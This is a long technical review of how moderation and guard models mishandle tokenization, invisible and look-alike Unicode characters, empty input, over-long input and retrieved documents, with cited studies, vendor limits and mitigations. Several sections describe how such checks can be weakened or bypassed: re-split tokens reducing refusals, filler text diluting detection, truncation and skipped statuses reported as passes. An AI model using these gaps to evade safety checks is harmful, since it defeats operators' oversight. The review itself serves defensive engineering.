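A message that takes 480 tokens for one model may take 600 for another, so the protected model's token count does not show whether the message fits a check limited to 512 tokens. Some tokenizers also convert text to lower case or remove accents before splitting it. Some replace every character outside their vocabulary with the same "unknown" marker, so a guard model that uses one cannot distinguish between characters that the protected model may read correctly.

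Several studies have tested how models handle text split into tokens in a way their own tokenizers would never produce. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three instruction-tuned models the questions from 20 benchmarks, changing only how the text was split. One condition used a random, finer split than normal, and the other split the text into single characters. The table shows the share of normal performance each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks.

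| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The averages combine very different results across tasks. Splitting text into single characters cut OLMo-2's score on an easy science test from 85.4% to 36.4%, but did not lower Qwen's score on a reading test. Unusual splits sometimes even helped. Grouping digits in threes from the right, as people do, raised Llama's accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%.

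Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, followed OLMo-2 through its training. The way a text was split into tokens affected the model's internal state less as training went on, but the effect did not disappear, and it grew in the final layer. Different splits of the same programming or mathematics problem also led to different answers, and the model solved some problems with other splits that it failed with the normal one.

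Changing how a text is split into tokens may affect a model's ability to understand it and its ability to recognise it as harmful differently. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) tested all 526 possible single splits in 20 sentences. Most had little effect on how well OLMo-2 predicted a given continuation, and 39% improved the prediction, but a few made it much worse. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state, to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. It recognised every harmful prompt with the normal split but only 60.3% with random splits. Deliberately chosen splits weakened the model's refusals further. Training on re-split prompts largely restored them but somewhat reduced general accuracy.

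These experiments used general chat models, so they are indirect evidence about guard models. Non-standard splits should also be uncommon, because in an ordinary chat service users send text and the service's own tokenizer splits it. They can still occur if an application tokenizes parts of a prompt separately and joins the results, or if an interface accepts tokens directly. A typing error or an invisible character inside a word has a similar effect, because the word no longer matches an entry in the tokenizer's vocabulary and is split into shorter pieces.

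### Measured effects on classifiers

Nicholas Boucher and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2021 with *Bad Characters*, which reported that a few invisible, look-alike or reordering characters could badly degrade many language systems, including commercial ones. Most later work also treated these characters as a way to hide something, but they can get harmless text flagged too.

Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested nine detectors of AI-written text on two collections of human and machine writing. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of unaltered human documents, then made the same changes to the human and machine text. When they added zero-width characters, a detector based on word predictability flagged 98% of the human documents in one collection and all 1,440 in the other. Another detector, Fast-DetectGPT, flagged 2% of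 human documents when it ran on a small language model and 99.9% when it ran on the pair of models its developers recommend, even though that pair is more accurate on clean text.

The percentages probably overstate the effect of invisible characters that appear by accident. The test documents contained so many that almost no run of three letters survived intact, whereas a paragraph from a web page might contain one or two. Detectors of AI writing judge style rather than harm, so a content check may react less strongly, or in the opposite direction.

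Shill and Nandi cleaned the text by removing zero-width characters, replacing look-alike characters using a table of 47 pairs, collapsing repeated spaces and applying NFKC. This reduced the share of human documents wrongly flagged by the predictability-based detector from 98.5% to 1.0%. The cleaning restored 97% of the documents byte for byte, and the rest differed only because NFKC had changed characters that were in the originals.

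A longer table of look-alikes gave worse results. The Consortium's full list removed 98.0% of the substituted characters, against 61.8% for the short table, but it did not restore detection and raised false alarms on unaltered human text for four of the nine detectors. This is probably partly because the list is meant for comparing names, not cleaning prose. It treats the digit 1, capital I and small l as the same character, and it replaces m with "rn".

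Cleaning text at the wrong stage can also do harm. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes another detector of AI writing, whose first version normalised both its training data and the texts it scored. Normalising the training data removed the altered examples that the model could have learned from. The final version trains on raw text and normalises only when it scores.

There is less evidence on content checks themselves. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier, attributes the classifier's remaining errors to altered spelling and adds a cleaning step before scoring. That explanation seems incomplete, because the classifier did worse on some normally spelled hate speech than on hate speech with added spaces in the paper's own tests. Tables built for European alphabets also don't cover other scripts. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) provides 980 examples for testing how language models moderate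 Chinese text with altered characters. It pairs each altered version with its original so that testers can isolate the effect of the change.

### What cleaning removes

Removing every invisible character damages ordinary writing. Standard Persian spelling uses the zero-width non-joiner inside many words to keep the letters on either side from joining, for example after the prefix in *mi-khāham* ("I want"). The emoji for a woman who works in technology consists of a woman, a zero-width joiner and a laptop, and deleting the joiner splits it into two emoji. The emoji for the flag of Scotland is a black flag followed by invisible tag characters, and deleting them leaves only the black flag, which has quite different associations.

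The *DeBERTa-ConPara* pipeline removes all of these characters and also strips accents. In Spanish text, this would turn *años* ("years") into *anos* ("anuses"), so a customer who writes that they have owned a kettle for two *años* could trigger a filter for sexual content.

### Rejecting, normalising or flagging

Rejection is appropriate for input that breaks a clear rule. Invalid UTF-8 in a request from a modern program nearly always means a fault, and the sender's developer can use the error message to fix it. Rejection is a poor response to old emails and uploaded files, because their senders often can't repair them. It makes no sense for look-alike or invisible characters, which are all valid Unicode.

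Normalisation converts unusual text into a form the check can recognise, without requiring users to change anything. If the pipeline cleans only the check's copy, however, the protected model still receives the original, so the check and the model again see different text. Sending the cleaned text to the model removes that difference but also passes on cleaning errors, such as the recipe with eleven halves of a teaspoon. Another solution is to score both the original and the cleaned text and act on the higher score. Cleaning leaves most messages unchanged, and the check needs a second score only when the two versions differ. This approach will raise some extra false alarms, including the one about the Spanish kettle.

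Flagging leaves the text unchanged and records an unusual feature, such as a word that mixes Latin and Cyrillic letters. An operator can send flagged messages to a slower check or a person. A 2025 detector by Sai Teja and colleagues, which Shill and Nandi describe, combines flagging with normalisation by also giving its classifier the difference between the raw and cleaned text. A crude flag will single out particular groups of users. For example, counting every zero-width character would flag most Persian speakers, so a fairer rule counts only those in places where they have no known function, such as between two Latin letters.

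The best response therefore depends on what the pipeline finds:

| Finding | Reasonable default |
|---|---|
| Invalid bytes in a request from software | Reject with a clear error |
| Invalid bytes in an old email or file | Replace, count the replacements, and record "no verdict" if there are many |
| Two forms of the same accented letter | Apply NFC for both the check and the model |
| Ligatures, superscripts and fractions | Apply NFKC to an extra copy for the check |
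| Look-alikes from another alphabet within a word | Flag, and score an extra copy cleaned with a short table |
| Invisible characters | Keep those that a script or emoji needs, and flag unusual numbers of others |

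## Empty and blank text

A moderation check usually has to return a result even when a message is empty and there is no text to assess. The customer may have pressed Enter by accident or sent a photograph without a caption. These cases need different responses, but programs often discard the information that would distinguish them.

### Five kinds of emptiness

In JSON, a text field can be empty in five ways:

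| Case | Example | A common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missing field | `{}` | The sender put the text in another field or sent none |
| Null | `{"text": null}` | An assistant message contains only a tool call |
| Empty string | `{"text": ""}` | A user submitted an empty box |
| White space only | `{"text": " \n "}` | A program extracted text from a page that had none |
| Characters that display as nothing | `{"text": "\u200b"}` | Somebody copied an invisible character from a web page |

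Programmers often test for missing text with a condition such as `if not text` in Python or `if (!text)` in JavaScript. Both conditions treat null and the empty string alike, and both count a string of spaces as text. Converting Python's null value to a string produces the word "None", and the moderation check then scores this harmless word as if a user had written it.

An empty string can also result from an earlier block. Guardrails AI distributes ready-made checks called validators, including one for toxic language that can replace a whole text with an empty string if it predicts that the text is toxic. If the next component treats empty text as clean, it logs a pass for content that the validator removed.

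### Where trimming functions disagree

Programs usually detect blank text by trimming white space from both ends and seeing whether anything is left. The answer depends on the programming language and sometimes on its version:

| Trimming function | No-break space (U+00A0) | Zero-width space (U+200B) | Byte-order mark (U+FEFF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python `strip()` | Removes | Keeps | Keeps |
| JavaScript `trim()` | Removes | Keeps | Removes |
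| .NET `Trim()`, up to 3.5 SP1 | Removes | Removes | Removes |
| .NET `Trim()`, from version 4 | Removes | Keeps | Keeps |
| Tcl 8.6 `string trim` | Removes | Removes | Removes |
| Shopify Liquid `strip` | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |

Mankoff (2011), in *string.strip Does Not Remove Zero-Width-Space (ZWSP)*, reported Python's behaviour as a bug after his code failed to recognise a string from another company as blank, although it contained only white space. The Python developers closed the report as "not a bug" because Unicode does not class the zero-width space as white space. Mankoff wrote to the Unicode Technical Committee and learned that Unicode had classed it as white space until version 4.0.1. One developer added that keeping the character does no harm because it has no width, which is true when a program trims text for display but not when it uses the same function to check whether a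 message is blank.

The other languages differ in which characters they treat as white space. JavaScript's standard includes the byte-order mark in its list, according to Mozilla's *Whitespace*. Microsoft changed .NET's list in version 4, so upgrading an application can change which messages it treats as blank. Nijtmans (2012), in *Unicode Support for 'string is space' and 'string trim'*, proposed that Tcl keep trimming characters that Unicode no longer classes as white space, and the proposal was adopted. The template language Liquid, which Shopify's online shops use, removes only ASCII white space, according to the forum report *Liquid 'strip' filter only removes ASCII whitespace, ignores Unicode whitespace*.

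Programs that follow the same standard can also differ in which characters they trim. In 2012, Chrome's JavaScript engine removed the zero-width space while Firefox kept it (V8, *String.prototype.trim() trims 0x200b ZERO WIDTH SPACE*, 2012). Safari still removed it in 2014 (Nielsen, *String.prototype.trim removes U+200B from strings*, 2014). At that time, the same message could be blank in one customer's browser and not in another's.

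The byte-order mark is the most likely source of trouble today. Some text editors put this invisible character at the start of a file to identify the encoding. Suppose a customer saves an empty file in such an editor and uploads it to the shop. JavaScript on the web page trims the mark and reports that the file is blank, but a Python service that decodes the file as ordinary UTF-8 keeps the mark, counts one character and sends it to the guard model, which returns a score.

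A more reliable test ignores white space, control characters and everything that Unicode lists as "default ignorable", which covers most invisible characters. If nothing else is left, the text is blank. The test still misses some characters, such as the blank Braille pattern, which counts as a symbol. The pipeline should use the stripped copy only for this test, because Persian words and many emoji need some of the removed characters. It also helps to run the test once at the start and pass the result along with the message, so that later components don't each apply their own trimming function.

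### What a classifier returns for no content

A simple linear classifier counts words or other features, multiplies each count by a learned weight and adds a constant b, called the bias. It then converts the total to a score between 0 and 1:

score = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here x is the list of counts and w is the list of weights. In an empty text every count is zero, so the score is sigmoid(b). If b = −3, the score is about 0.047, whatever the user meant to send. With a threshold of 0.5, the pipeline records "no violation found". With different training data, b might have been 0.2. The score would then be about 0.55, and the check would flag every empty message.

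The same thing happens with text that contains none of the classifier's features. For example, a Russian message sent to a classifier with an English vocabulary can get exactly the same score as an empty string.

Most current guard models are transformers, a type of neural network that usually adds special tokens to mark where a text begins and ends. When the input is empty, a transformer classifier processes only those tokens, so a given version of the model returns the same result every time, apart from tiny numerical differences between machines.

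A generative guard's prompt also contains instructions and the policy, so its verdict on an empty message depends on those as well. The prompt's design also determines how the guard handles a missing response from the protected model. *ProGuard* (2025) describes a guard for text and images that judges the response only if it receives one, and otherwise returns a verdict on the query alone. Other guards' prompts always include a slot for the response. If the caller omits the response, the software fills the slot with an empty string and the guard judges that.

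Research on general language models suggests that a guard's verdict on empty text can be arbitrary. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao and colleagues (2021) gave models a prompt with a few worked examples, followed by an input with no content, so any preference for one answer had to come from the model or the prompt. The preference changed with the choice, order and format of the examples. Editing a guard's instructions may likewise change its verdict on empty text.

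Zhao and colleagues used this preference to correct the model's answers to real questions. They averaged its output for three inputs: "N/A", a mask placeholder and the empty string. *RBCorr* (2026) explains that the correction amounts to dividing each answer's probability by its average probability on these inputs. Suppose a model gives "unsafe" an average of 30% and "safe" 70% on these inputs, and 40% and 60% on a real message. Dividing gives 40/30 = 1.33 for "unsafe" and 60/70 = 0.86 for "safe". After rescaling to total 100%, "unsafe" has 61%, so the verdict changes from "safe" to "unsafe". The method treats an even split as the correct starting point, which would be a poor assumption for a chat service where nearly all messages are harmless.

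Later work found that "content-free" inputs are not neutral. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023), replacing "N/A" with a single random English word improved the overall performance of GPT-J, an open language model. After correction with "N/A", GPT-J leaned slightly more towards the positive class, and a longer run of "N/A" strengthened that lean, while the same number of random English words did not. When tested on detecting hate speech in tweets, GPT-J leaned towards answering "hate". Correcting with random words from the tweets gradually reduced this bias, but only when the researchers used enough of them.

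*Batch Calibration* (2023) reports that when a model compared two texts that were both "N/A", it tended to answer that one followed from the other, apparently because they matched. Some checks similarly compare a chatbot's answer with a source document to test whether they agree. If a fault leaves both empty, such a check might report perfect agreement.

Different kinds of meaningless text can also get very different results. *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models* (2024) scored how naturally the phrase "It is about ..." follows various meaningless inputs. The probability was 0.9979 after "A message without purpose.", 0.0267 after "123abc" and 0.0008 after a row of slashes.

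None of these experiments tested guard models on empty messages, but operators can easily do so by scoring an empty string, a space and a few invisible characters after every change to the model or its prompt. A score near the threshold means the next update could start blocking every empty message.

### What current checks do with empty text

Many services avoid the question by rejecting empty text before it reaches a model, but their rules differ:

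| Check | Text missing | Text is an empty string |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco AI Defense | Error | Error if it is the last message |
| Sieve | Error | Error |
| Inworld, standalone text | Error | No error documented |
| Bedrock, `GuardrailChecksContentBlock` | Allowed | Shorter than the minimum length of 1 |
| Bedrock, `GuardrailTextBlock` | Not allowed | No minimum length stated |

Cisco's *API Error Messages* lists separate errors for a request with no messages and one whose last message is empty, so a developer can find the fault more easily. Sieve's *Moderate Text* gives the same error message for a missing field and an empty one. Inworld's *Create moderation* requires a string but sets no minimum length, so an empty string satisfies the published format. If the service accepts an empty string and the classifier finds nothing wrong, the response would be the same as for harmless text such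 as "Hello world!"

The two rules in Amazon's Bedrock guardrail service are nearly opposites. AWS's *GuardrailChecksContentBlock* lets a developer leave the text out but not send an empty string, while its *GuardrailTextBlock* requires the text but states no minimum length. A minimum length of 1 doesn't guarantee meaningful text, since a single space satisfies it. Cisco's error message says "empty" but the explanation next to it says "blank", so a developer would have to test what happens to a message of spaces.

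All of this evidence comes from documentation, and some vendors' documentation doesn't cover empty text. OpenAI's moderation guide gives no rule for an empty string. Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* doesn't mention empty text either, but it describes a `block_on_error` setting, which blocks a request when the moderation service fails. If an empty message caused such a failure, this setting would determine whether the message was blocked, even though the operator probably chose it with outages in mind.

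Software libraries can also lack a way to report that there was nothing to judge. The open-source toolkit LLM Guard returns the text, a true-or-false validity value and a risk score, according to Protect AI's *Prompt Injection Scanner*. It must therefore mark an empty prompt as valid or invalid unless the scanner raises an error. Cankurt's *LLM Guard* reports that the project is archived and had its last release in May 2025, so this is unlikely to change.

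Rejecting empty text protects the check from meaningless input, but it can break ordinary software. An AI agent often calls a tool without writing anything to the user, and some models then produce an empty piece of text next to the call. zerone0x (2026), in *fix(provider): filter empty text content blocks for Bedrock*, reported that Bedrock rejected requests from the coding agent opencode because they contained these empty pieces. The agent's code already dropped them for Anthropic's own service, and the proposed fix was to drop them for Bedrock too. A check can also drop empty text, as long as it keeps the tool call.

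### When empty text can safely pass

If the whole request is empty, passing it is correct because it has no content that could break a policy. Blocking it would tell a customer who pressed Enter too soon that they had committed a violation. The application can skip the call to the protected model and ask the customer to type a question. The log should record "empty" as the reason for the pass, so that operators can spot a sudden rise in empty messages, which probably indicates a fault in the extraction code.

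Passing a request because its text is empty is wrong when the request contains other content. A photograph with no caption still needs an image check, because a text check doesn't assess the image.

Tool calls are easier to overlook. According to its guide, the input check in agentgateway, a gateway that can send requests to Bedrock's guardrails, covers the system prompt, ordinary messages and tool results by default, but not the arguments of tool calls. Suppose the shop's assistant writes no text and calls an email tool with a 300-word message to a customer. When that turn goes back to the model in the conversation history, the check receives an empty message unless the operator has changed the setting. OpenAI checks tool-call arguments and outputs that appear in the conversation, but not the names and descriptions of tools.

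If a customer asks a question and then sends a blank message, the protected model receives both and will probably answer the question. A check that reads only the last message, which is Inworld's default for conversations, covers only the blank one. Unless the application has already checked the question, it should check the last message that has content.

An empty prompt can still lead to a harmful answer. A language model continues whatever text precedes its answer, and that text still includes the developer's instructions and the markers between turns. A shop's assistant, for example, may reply with a greeting or with something unrelated to the shop. The system can reasonably skip the input check, but it still has to check the output.

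### Google Drive and the digit 1

Moderation systems can also wrongly flag nearly empty content. In January 2022, Emily Dolson, an assistant professor at Michigan State University, uploaded test files for an algorithms course to Google Drive. Google's automated system flagged one of them, which contained only the digit 1, for copyright infringement. *Google Drive Flags Text Files With “1” or “0” As Copyright Infringements* reports that TorrentFreak's staff reproduced the error within an hour, including with a file that contained only a 0. Owners of the flagged files kept them but could no longer share them publicly. Google told the owners by email that "a review cannot be requested for this restriction".

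The fault affected other numbers as well. Techdirt's *Google Drive's Autodetector For Copyright Infringement Is Locking Up Nearly Empty Files* (2022) reports that Chris Jefferson ran a larger test, uploading more than 2,000 files that each contained a single number. Google soon flagged ten of the numbers, or about 0.5%. Google never published a total, and said only that the problem had affected "a small number of Drive files". The company said in a statement of 26 January, quoted in TechRadar's *Google Drive is locking some people’s files for no reason*, that it had corrected all known cases and taken steps to protect new files, but it did not give a cause.

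The following month, users reported copyright flags on .DS_Store files, which Apple computers create automatically to store folder settings. Vumetric's *Google Drive flags macOS '.DS_Store' files for copyright violation* (2022) suggests that Google compares checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents, and that a harmless file might by chance have the same checksum as a copyrighted one. A simpler possibility is that the flagged files were identical to files on Google's blocklist, since identical files always have the same checksum. If somebody's copyrighted collection included a file containing only "1" and Google blocklisted every file in it, all identical files would match. This would also explain why Google flagged some numbers and not others, though Google has not confirmed it.

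If that is the cause, the system correctly matched the files against a bad list, so a better classifier would not have helped. Keeping very short and automatically generated files off the list would fix the problem, since a match on one byte is not evidence of copying. A way to request a review would also have let Dolson report the error directly to Google instead of on Twitter.

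## Inputs longer than the check can read

A message can also be too long for the check to read. If the shop's customer pastes in a year of correspondence, the thread may exceed the check's limit even though the chatbot can read all of it. The system then has to reject the message, cut it short, skip the check or split the text into pieces.

### Reject, cut, skip or split

| Response | What the check reads | What the calling program learns |
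|---|---|---|
| Reject | Nothing | An error message gives the reason |
| Cut | The part that fits | Often nothing, because the verdict looks normal |
| Skip | Nothing, or only part | A "skipped" status, or an ordinary pass |
| Split | All of the text, in pieces | A verdict for each piece, or one for the whole |

Rejection is hard to overlook because the application gets an error, and it can then ask the customer for a shorter message. But most long documents are harmless, and a customer with a complicated complaint may have no shorter version to send.

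Cutting the input to fit keeps the service running at no extra cost but leaves part of the text unread. Skipping the check leaves all of it unread, but the application can act on a "skipped" status, whereas it can't distinguish a verdict on a fragment from a verdict on the whole text. The main danger is a system that skips the check and reports a pass. *CASHEWS* (2026), a paper on finding malicious software packages with language models, lists skipping among the ways detectors handle files too large for the model.

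Splitting covers everything without turning anyone away, though it takes several calls to the check and creates problems where the pieces meet.

### A partial reading with a normal verdict

Inworld's moderation service rejects any input larger than 32,768 bytes with an error. It accepts smaller inputs, but its classifier reads only about 3 KB, or roughly 500 words of English. In a standalone text, the classifier reads the beginning and the end. In a conversation, it reads the first message and the most recent turns. When the classifier skips text, the response still has the usual success code and a normal verdict, with "no indication that part of the text was not classified".

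If the customer's thread is 6 KB long, the classifier reads about half of it. At the maximum size of 32,768 bytes, it reads about 3,000 bytes, or 9%. One more byte would produce an error, but a developer who stays just under the maximum may never learn that most of the thread went unchecked. Developers could easily mistake the 32,768-byte limit for the inspection limit, because it is the only one that produces an error.

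Inworld explains this in its documentation and advises customers to split long texts into chunks of about 3 KB. A text of the maximum size makes 11 chunks and one request can hold 16, so a single request can cover the whole text. A response field with the number of bytes classified would also help, because applications could then detect truncation without knowing the limit in advance.

If a check has to cut an input, reading both ends is a reasonable compromise, since people often put their question before or after the text they paste. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a similar approach for a guard model that checks AI answers. The developers trained the model on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, and scoring a window at each end of an answer roughly doubles the coverage. If an answer is longer than the two windows combined, its middle still goes unchecked.

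### Model Armor in 2025 and 2026

In mid-2025, Google Cloud listed a limit of 2,000 tokens for Model Armor's prompt-attack filter, 10,000 for its filters for harmful content and child sexual abuse material, and 130,000 for its filter for sensitive data such as personal details. Above the limit, detection became less accurate, "but no error is returned". The documentation did not specify whether the filters truncated the text or read all of it less reliably. Either way, an application could not tell a clean result on a short email from an unreliable one on a long thread.

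By late 2026, Google Cloud had raised the limit to 65,536 tokens for all of these filters except the one for sensitive data, which reads up to 0.5 MB. For prompt attacks, that is a 33-fold increase. The result now also depends on whether the text was within the limit:

| Length of text | Filter finds a match | Filter finds no match |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit | `MATCH_FOUND` | `NO_MATCH_FOUND` |
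| Over the limit | `MATCH_FOUND` | `EXECUTION_SKIPPED`, with a message giving the reason |

This design is sensible because a filter can flag a text after finding one violation but must read the whole text to clear it. The name `EXECUTION_SKIPPED` is slightly misleading, since a filter that finds a match in an over-limit text must have read some of it. The change helps only if the application doesn't treat the new status as a pass.

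Model Armor's filter for malicious links has no token limit, but it scans only the first 256 links in a prompt or response. Google Cloud does not describe a skipped status for the remaining links. A product catalogue or a report with a long list of references could easily contain more than 256, so an application that relies on this filter may need to count the links itself.

Exclusion rules, which customers write to stop a filter from reacting to particular words or patterns, are the other complication. Model Armor applies them only to the first 0.5 MB of text. If a longer text contains a match that no rule excludes in that portion, the filter returns `EXECUTION_SKIPPED` rather than `MATCH_FOUND`, because it can't confirm how the rules apply to the full text. A skipped status can therefore mean that the filter did find something, and only the accompanying message shows whether it did, so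 the message is worth logging.

### Published limits

Providers state their limits in different units, and some don't explain what happens to inputs that exceed them. Sightengine, which sells text and image moderation, limits texts to 10,000 characters and asks customers with longer ones to get in touch. In its answer about maximum length, the company doesn't say whether the service rejects longer texts or truncates them.

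A limit may also appear only in the code. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (Subasi and Chudziak, 2026) examines MTikGuard, a research classifier that judges TikTok videos partly by their speech and on-screen text. The original MTikGuard paper gives no maximum text length, but the classifier's training code cuts everything after 64 tokens because nobody changed a default setting.

| Check | Limit | What happens above it |
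|---|---|---|
| Inworld | 32,768 bytes accepted, about 3 KB read | Silent cut above 3 KB, error above 32,768 bytes |
| Model Armor: prompt attacks, harmful content | 65,536 tokens | Skipped status if there is no match |
| Model Armor: sensitive data | 0.5 MB | Skipped status if there is no match |
| Model Armor: malicious links | 256 links | Later links go unscanned |
| Sightengine | 10,000 characters | Not stated |
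| *HaloGuard 2.0* | Trained on up to 2,048 tokens | Scores a window at each end |
| MTikGuard | 64 tokens | Cut |

### Why bytes, characters and tokens don't convert evenly

The same question can take up very different amounts of a limit in different languages. In UTF-8, an English letter takes one byte, a Russian letter two and a common Chinese character three. The table shows how many copies of a short question would fit within Inworld's 3 KB (3,072 bytes) and Sightengine's 10,000 characters, ignoring any separators:

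| "Where is my order?" | Characters | Bytes | Copies in 3,072 bytes | Copies in 10,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English: Where is my order? | 18 | 18 | 170 | 555 |
| Russian: Где мой заказ? | 14 | 25 | 122 | 714 |
| Chinese: 我的订单在哪里？ | 8 | 24 | 128 | 1,250 |

English speakers can say the most under a byte limit and the least under a character limit, so no single conversion factor can make the two limits equivalent for everyone.

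The amount of text that fits within a token limit depends on the tokenizer and the type of text as well as the language. Google Cloud uses the common rule that a token is about four characters, which makes 65,536 tokens equal to 262,144 characters. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) tested that rule with ten tokenizers on eight types of text, including essays, code, web pages and the digits of pi. The number of characters per token differed between the least and most efficient tokenizers by about 20% to 50% for most types of text, and by 100% for digits and emoji. The type of text mattered more than the tokenizer. Most tokenizers fitted nearly ten times as many characters into a token for essays or code as for emoji.

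Unusual strings use an especially large number of tokens for their length. In an example from *CASHEWS*, "Hello World" takes two tokens, but the seven-character program identifier `_0x50e6` takes six. So a customer who pastes in a page of tracking numbers may exceed a token limit that a page of ordinary prose would not reach.

A token limit can also cut more text from some languages than from others. Subasi and Chudziak rebuilt MTikGuard's pipeline and measured how much of the text from each of 790 test clips fit within the 64-token limit. The median was 76.2% for English clips and 57.4% for Vietnamese ones, a difference that was barely statistically significant. They attribute the gap to the tokenizer, which used 6.9% more tokens per character for Vietnamese, but that seems too small to explain all of it. The Vietnamese clips may also have contained somewhat more text. The researchers found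 no significant difference in the amount but could not rule one out.

Subasi and Chudziak's study is evidence that the classifier reads clips from some language groups less fully than clips from others, but it does not yet show that the cut changed any decision. They didn't retrain the classifier with a higher limit, and they had only 12 to 142 harmless clips per language group for comparing false alarms.

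Operators can choose a limit by measuring their own traffic. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026), a paper on small models that make a decision in a single pass, recommends running a sample of real inputs through the check's own tokenizer and calculating

window needed = tokens for instructions + 1 separator + 99th percentile of text length

Suppose the instructions take 192 tokens and 99% of customer messages have 700 tokens or fewer. The window needs at least 893 tokens, so 1,024 is a convenient choice. Up to one message in a hundred could still exceed it, so the pipeline also needs a rule for messages over the limit. The paper advises against relying on the model's confidence to detect cut-off messages, since confidence can be high even when the model has read only a fragment. Raising the limit on a trained model may not help much either. The paper's models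 were trained on inputs of 512 or 1,024 tokens, and a larger window alone recovered little of the lost accuracy.

### Length and dilution

A guard model can read every word of a long text and still miss a violation it would catch in a short one. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) investigated why. They took short examples with known labels and surrounded them with harmless Wikipedia text, up to a total length of 32,768 words. As the text grew, the harmful passage made up a smaller share of it, which they call dilution. To separate the effect of dilution from that of length, they also made texts of the same lengths by repeating the harmful passage.

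| Filler around the harmful passage | Flagged at 256 words | Flagged at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless text | 76.0% | 25.1% |
| More copies of the same passage | 85.4% | 67.5% |

Detection fell by 51 percentage points with harmless filler and by 18 with copies, so Chen and colleagues concluded that dilution was the main cause. But if a model's window is too small for the whole text, the model may miss a passage that appears only once, while still reading at least one copy of a repeated passage. At the longest lengths, some of the drop attributed to dilution may therefore have occurred because the models never read the passage.

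The results for shorter texts are more convincing, because 1,024 words should fit comfortably in any of these models' windows. Llama Guard 3 flagged 66% of harmful passages in texts of 256 words but only 38% in texts of 1,024. The models also differed widely in how well they coped with harmless filler:

| Guard model | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
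| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict setting | 87.9% | 84.6% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 0.1% |

WildGuard's last figure partly reflects the scoring rule. At 32,768 words, the researchers' code could not read nearly 40% of its outputs as either "safe" or "unsafe", and they counted every such output as a wrong answer. An application that recorded "no verdict" and blocked the text would have stopped some of those passages.

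The researchers also measured attention in six of the models. Attention is the weight a language model gives each token of its input when it forms its answer, and the weights add up to 1. As the length grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the filler took a growing share of the attention, and the harmful passage's share fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level. The models' preference for "unsafe" over "safe" also shrank.

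In a further experiment with texts of about 8,000 words or more, Chen and colleagues hid everything except the harmful passage, and detection rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they instead left only an equally short piece of harmless filler visible, the models still flagged 24.0% of cases. This surprisingly high rate suggests that some of the correct flags on long texts had little to do with the harmful passage.

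The pattern was similar with filler other than Wikipedia articles, which are an artificial setting for a harmful request. For the same six models, detection fell by 41 points with real chat conversations, 35 with program code and 33 with Chinese text. Detection was slightly better when the filler was on the same topic as the passage. Real messages usually stick to a topic, so tests with random filler probably overstate the effect a little.

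### Verdicts that change when documents are added

Many chatbots retrieve documents related to a question and add them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The shop's assistant might add its returns policy and a product manual to the question about the kettle. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, tested whether such additions change a guard model's verdict. They gave five models 6,795 harmful questions, first alone and then with five related Wikipedia passages. The models were Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and two general OpenAI models with instructions to act as guards. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the verdict changed:

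flip rate = cases with a different verdict / all cases

On average, the verdict on the question flipped in 10.9% of cases, ranging from 3% to 24% across the models. About 72% of those flips turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. The researchers ran a similar test on more than 54,000 AI answers, leaving each answer unchanged and adding the documents only to the question that the guard model read with it. Verdicts flipped in 8.4% of cases. The answers had no labels, so the researchers examined 150 of the flips by hand and judged 64% of them changes for the worse.

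The pattern was the opposite for 1,569 harmless questions that sound dangerous. About 14% of verdicts flipped, and only a third of those flips were for the worse. Encyclopedia text seems to push guard models towards "safe", which corrects some false alarms but also makes them miss some violations. A shop that adds its own manuals to every prompt might see fewer complaints about wrongly blocked questions and conclude that the check had improved.

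Most of this effect appeared with a single document. Using up to ten raised the flip rate only slightly, so She and colleagues doubt that length is the main cause. Chen and colleagues found a steady decline, but the two studies measured different things. A flip rate includes changes in both directions, so it can stay level while the errors get worse. For Llama Guard 4, the share of flips that were for the worse rose from 55% with one document to 95% with ten. The retrieval prompts also followed a standard template that combined the question with the documents, which may make the question easier to find, while Chen's team placed unlabeled harmful passages inside running text.

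The obvious remedies helped only a little. Instructing the guard models to ignore retrieved documents reduced flips in most tests, but for four of the five models it increased the share of question flips that made the verdict worse. Longer reasoning lowered the larger OpenAI model's flip rate by about 0.5 points for questions and 1.5 for answers, but the smaller one ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases. If the application still has the customer's question in a separate field, it can check the question and the documents separately.

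### Position in the text

The position of a harmful passage can also affect whether a model notices it, but studies disagree about which positions are worst. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) asked three general chat models to pick out the harmful sentences from numbered lists of 600 to 6,000 tokens. The models missed more harmful sentences as the lists grew and generally did best with those near the beginning.

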